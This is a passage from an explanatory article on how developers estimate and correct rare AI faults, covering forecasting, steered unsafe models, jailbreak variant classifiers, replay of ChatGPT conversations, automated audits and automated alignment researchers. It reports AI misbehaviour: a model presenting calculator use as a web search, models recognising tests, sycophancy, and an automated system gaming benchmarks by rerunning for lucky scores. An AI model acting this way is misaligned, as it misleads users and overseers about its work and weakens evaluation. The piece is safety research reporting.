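| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in n adds about 0.41 to ψ, which divides −log p by 1.5. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%. A straight line through log p would have multiplied p by 100 at every step, reaching 100% in the last row and 10,000% in the next.

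A forecast this far beyond the data is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast in the last row would have been 0.3%. Using ten scores instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce a fixed sentence with harmful information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

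The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But a developer couldn't rely on a single forecast of this kind to tell whether a dangerous answer will appear once a year or once a day.

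The method also worked for more ordinary use. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method.

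In all these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Real users may ask different questions, and they find new uses for a more capable model. The tests also used Claude versions from 2024, several generations behind the current ones. The mathematics doesn't depend on the model, but the accuracy may not be the same for models that reason at length or work with tools.

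### Cheaper estimates and risky rewordings

Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt is expensive, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful information in other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make sampling cheaper with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by adding a direction to the model's internal state that makes harmful answers more common, and then correct for the change:

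estimated p = average of h(y) × P(y | x) / P_unsafe(y | x)

Here h(y) is 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 0.0005 times as likely as the unsafe version to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 10⁻⁴. In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for sycophancy, though that test used only 20 leading questions.

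The estimates can change greatly with the wording of a request. Another model reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without changing their meaning or adding tricks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

A developer who tests only the exact prompt from a complaint can therefore badly underestimate a fault. Rewording the prompt also makes the fault easier to correct. On-policy training would almost never sample a harmful answer at a rate of one in a million, but at 19%, about four in five groups of eight answers would contain at least one.

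Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This test was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both parts. The method also requires the model's parameters, which outside auditors usually can't get. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative for models that auditors can only prompt. For developers who already use Jones and colleagues' forecasts, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of single events to use as inputs to those forecasts.

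### Turning one failure into many examples

Once a developer has found a failure, a language model can write variants of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this as a defence against people who try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They assumed that the developer had seen each of six strategies succeed once. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 new attempts in the same style with other harmful aims. The researchers then used these attempts and harmless messages to train a classifier that screens what users send.

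The success rate of new attempts fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions that the classifier hadn't seen. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before. The average success rate of attempts was 12% when the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, compared with 1.3% when they used variants. So a developer with two complaints would do better to generate variants of them than to repeat them thousands of times.

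This defence does not change the chatbot itself, and somebody still has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues also warn that the defence may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) uses variants to retrain the chatbot. The system starts from one bad answer, and a language model proposes hypotheses about which kinds of prompt cause the fault. For each hypothesis, the system writes 20 prompts that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. It tries all the prompts on the chatbot and uses the results to form new hypotheses, each changing an earlier one in at most two ways. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 hypotheses. The system sets aside about a tenth of them for testing and trains the chatbot on good answers to the prompts for the rest, mixed with ordinary data.

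The harmless counterparts prevent the chatbot from learning an overly simple rule. In the sycophancy data, users dispute a correct answer in the harmful prompts and correct a mistake in the harmless ones. A chatbot that ignored every objection, as models did after consistency training, would fail on the harmless prompts.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the harmful sycophancy prompts the system had set aside and on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On a sycophancy test from other researchers, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The correction went beyond the original example, but the system's own test made it look more complete than it was. A model that omits a form of flattery from the training prompts it writes will probably omit it from the test prompts too.

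The results also depended on the chatbot. Llama-3.1-8B lost other abilities so easily that the system used ordinary data for 85% of the training, and the rate of sycophancy fell by little more than 2%.

### When do variants teach more than rewording?

A useful variant changes something that affects the right answer, or something that the model might mistake for the cause. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of variant and warns against mere paraphrases. This table applies them to the loss-making business plan:

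| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The details, while the right response stays the same | Another plan loses money because it leaves out wages |
| Negative | The fault disappears, though the prompt looks similar | A similar plan includes every cost and makes a profit |
| Boundary | One fact that decides the right answer | The rent is low enough for the original plan to break even |
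| Stress | The fault becomes harder to notice | The missing rent matters to one figure in a long loan application |

Suppose the developer instead trained the chatbot on a hundred rewordings of the original request. Angell and colleagues' estimates suggest that this can help a great deal with that request. But every example would still be about rent, and every right answer would be critical. The chatbot could do well in training by mentioning rent more often or criticising all business plans, and neither habit would help an owner who has forgotten wages.

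The number of examples matters less when the model has already learned the desired behaviour. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example can restore refusals in models that lost them through fine-tuning on harmful examples. Results differed by only 1% to 2% depending on which model wrote the safety example. The fine-tuned models had originally learned to refuse, so the example probably reactivated that habit. A chatbot that has always flattered its users has no better habit to recover, so it needs more varied examples.

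### Replaying real conversations

Forecasts and variants both start from a known fault. To look for unknown ones, a developer can test a new model on conversations that users had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders count known faults in these replies, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the company measures the same faults in real use to check its predictions.

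The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before. In 13 cases, a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in seven.

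Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions for 20 faults before looking at the real rates. In 11 of the 20 cases, replay was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured the assumption of no change.

The largest prediction error was for *calculator hacking*, a fault that users could easily overlook. The model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the real product, and suspect that the main one was in how replies were generated, which they have since corrected. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about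 2.5.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find a fault nobody has imagined. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers say that their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But they ran the audit after release, and calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Finding one fairly common fault doesn't show how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

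Replay makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Such recognition may have made the correction of covert actions look better than it was. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, its answer was yes for 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and at least 98.9% of those from the older kinds of test.

Tasks that use tools are harder to replay, because a file or website may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model could do real damage. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. The researchers gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. Another model, asked to tell real continuations from imitated ones, mistook the imitation for the real one in 49.5% of cases, close to chance. When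 the imitating model did not have the extra information, the rate was 11.6%.

### The rarest harms still escape

Replay can reveal only faults that appear in the sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A new fault that occurred in one conversation in 100,000, the rate assumed in the earlier reporting example, would fall below that threshold.

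A known fault at this rate is easier to find because a grader can look for it specifically. One million replayed conversations would contain about ten cases. At the earlier checker's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer would also get about 1,000 false alarms, which would take about 50 hours to review. Replay is practical because it covers only a sample of conversations, but for the same reason it misses very rare faults.

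The researchers suggest sampling more conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe model. This wouldn't reveal faults that depend on new uses, because the old conversations don't include those uses.

Privacy is a more serious problem. OpenAI automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users, but they may also hide harms. Someone who asks about a frightening symptom or an abusive partner may well choose a temporary chat, and users would probably share a medical report as an attachment.

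Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. When the OpenAI team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the predicted fault rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is accurate enough to show which faults are common, but WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little that resembles current tool use.

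### Automated audits

A developer can also use one model to test another without needing users' conversations. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a fault, invents a situation that might trigger it and talks to the chatbot over several turns. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Anthropic, 2026) automates the search for categories of user requests that reliably make a model violate its intended character. Someone still has to describe the fault, but doesn't have to know which situations cause it. For example, a developer who knows that the chatbot shouldn't flatter might learn from such a search that it flatters mainly people who mention a recent failure.

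Audits can miss even severe faults. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. The new tests should make similar incidents easier to predict, but Anthropic wrote them only after it knew what to look for.

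### AI systems that find their own corrections

Finding a fault helps little if nobody has time to work out a correction. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, that automates this work. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. They were not allowed to use a stronger model's answers as training data.

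The ten faults included sycophancy, deception, hallucination and privacy violations. For each fault, the system tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark it closed some share of the gap to a perfect result, and its score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so the system had to improve every benchmark.

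The researchers tested the methods in three other ways. The top method for each fault beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the system had no access to. Some held-out benchmarks were closely related to the visible ones, but the one for prompt injection, where hidden instructions mislead a model, tested the problem in tasks that use tools. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, the corrected models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length. The audits are the cleanest evidence because the researchers had already used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

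The corrections also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The safeguard against such damage rejected a method only when the loss exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the safeguard rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they stayed the same.

For deception, the system closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favors the system because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the system's figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they see it as evidence that such systems can supply promising methods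 for people to refine.

Progress on sycophancy was slower. In side experiments that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. A monitor also found that the system had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But the system had optimised for Petri audits in this trial, so the audits were no longer an independent test.

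All of this works only if the fault can be measured. Chen and colleagues say unknown and rare faults remain an unsolved problem, because the system can't improve without a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the corrections last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the faults could return.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Must someone have imagined the harm? | Cost to privacy | Labour and false alarms |
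|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, and there must be a way to detect it | None with invented prompts | Many answers per prompt; false alarms can inflate the highest scores |
| Variants of a failure | No, but someone must have seen it once | Low if the variants leave out personal details | Little human work; the chatbot may refuse harmless requests |
| Replay | No for the audit, yes for measuring rates | High | People must review alarms, most of them false for rare harms |
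| Automated audits | Usually the fault, but not the situation | None | Little human work; depends on the judge model |
| Automated researchers | Yes, with several benchmarks | None with public benchmarks | About $4 an hour for each AI researcher, plus human work on the benchmarks |

A company with many users should start with replay, which depends least on what its staff can imagine. When replay finds a failure, variants can supply the training data, unless the cause is a faulty reward that the developer can remove. Forecasting is most useful for harms so serious that the developer can't wait for a first case, such as help with chemical weapons. A small company with few conversations will have to rely more on audits and public data.

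Each method also needs a person or model that can recognise harm in a conversation. A good medical grader can spot a wrong dose that a patient would miss. But the conversation won't show whether the business owner followed the advice and lost her savings, so the company would have to ask her months later to find out.
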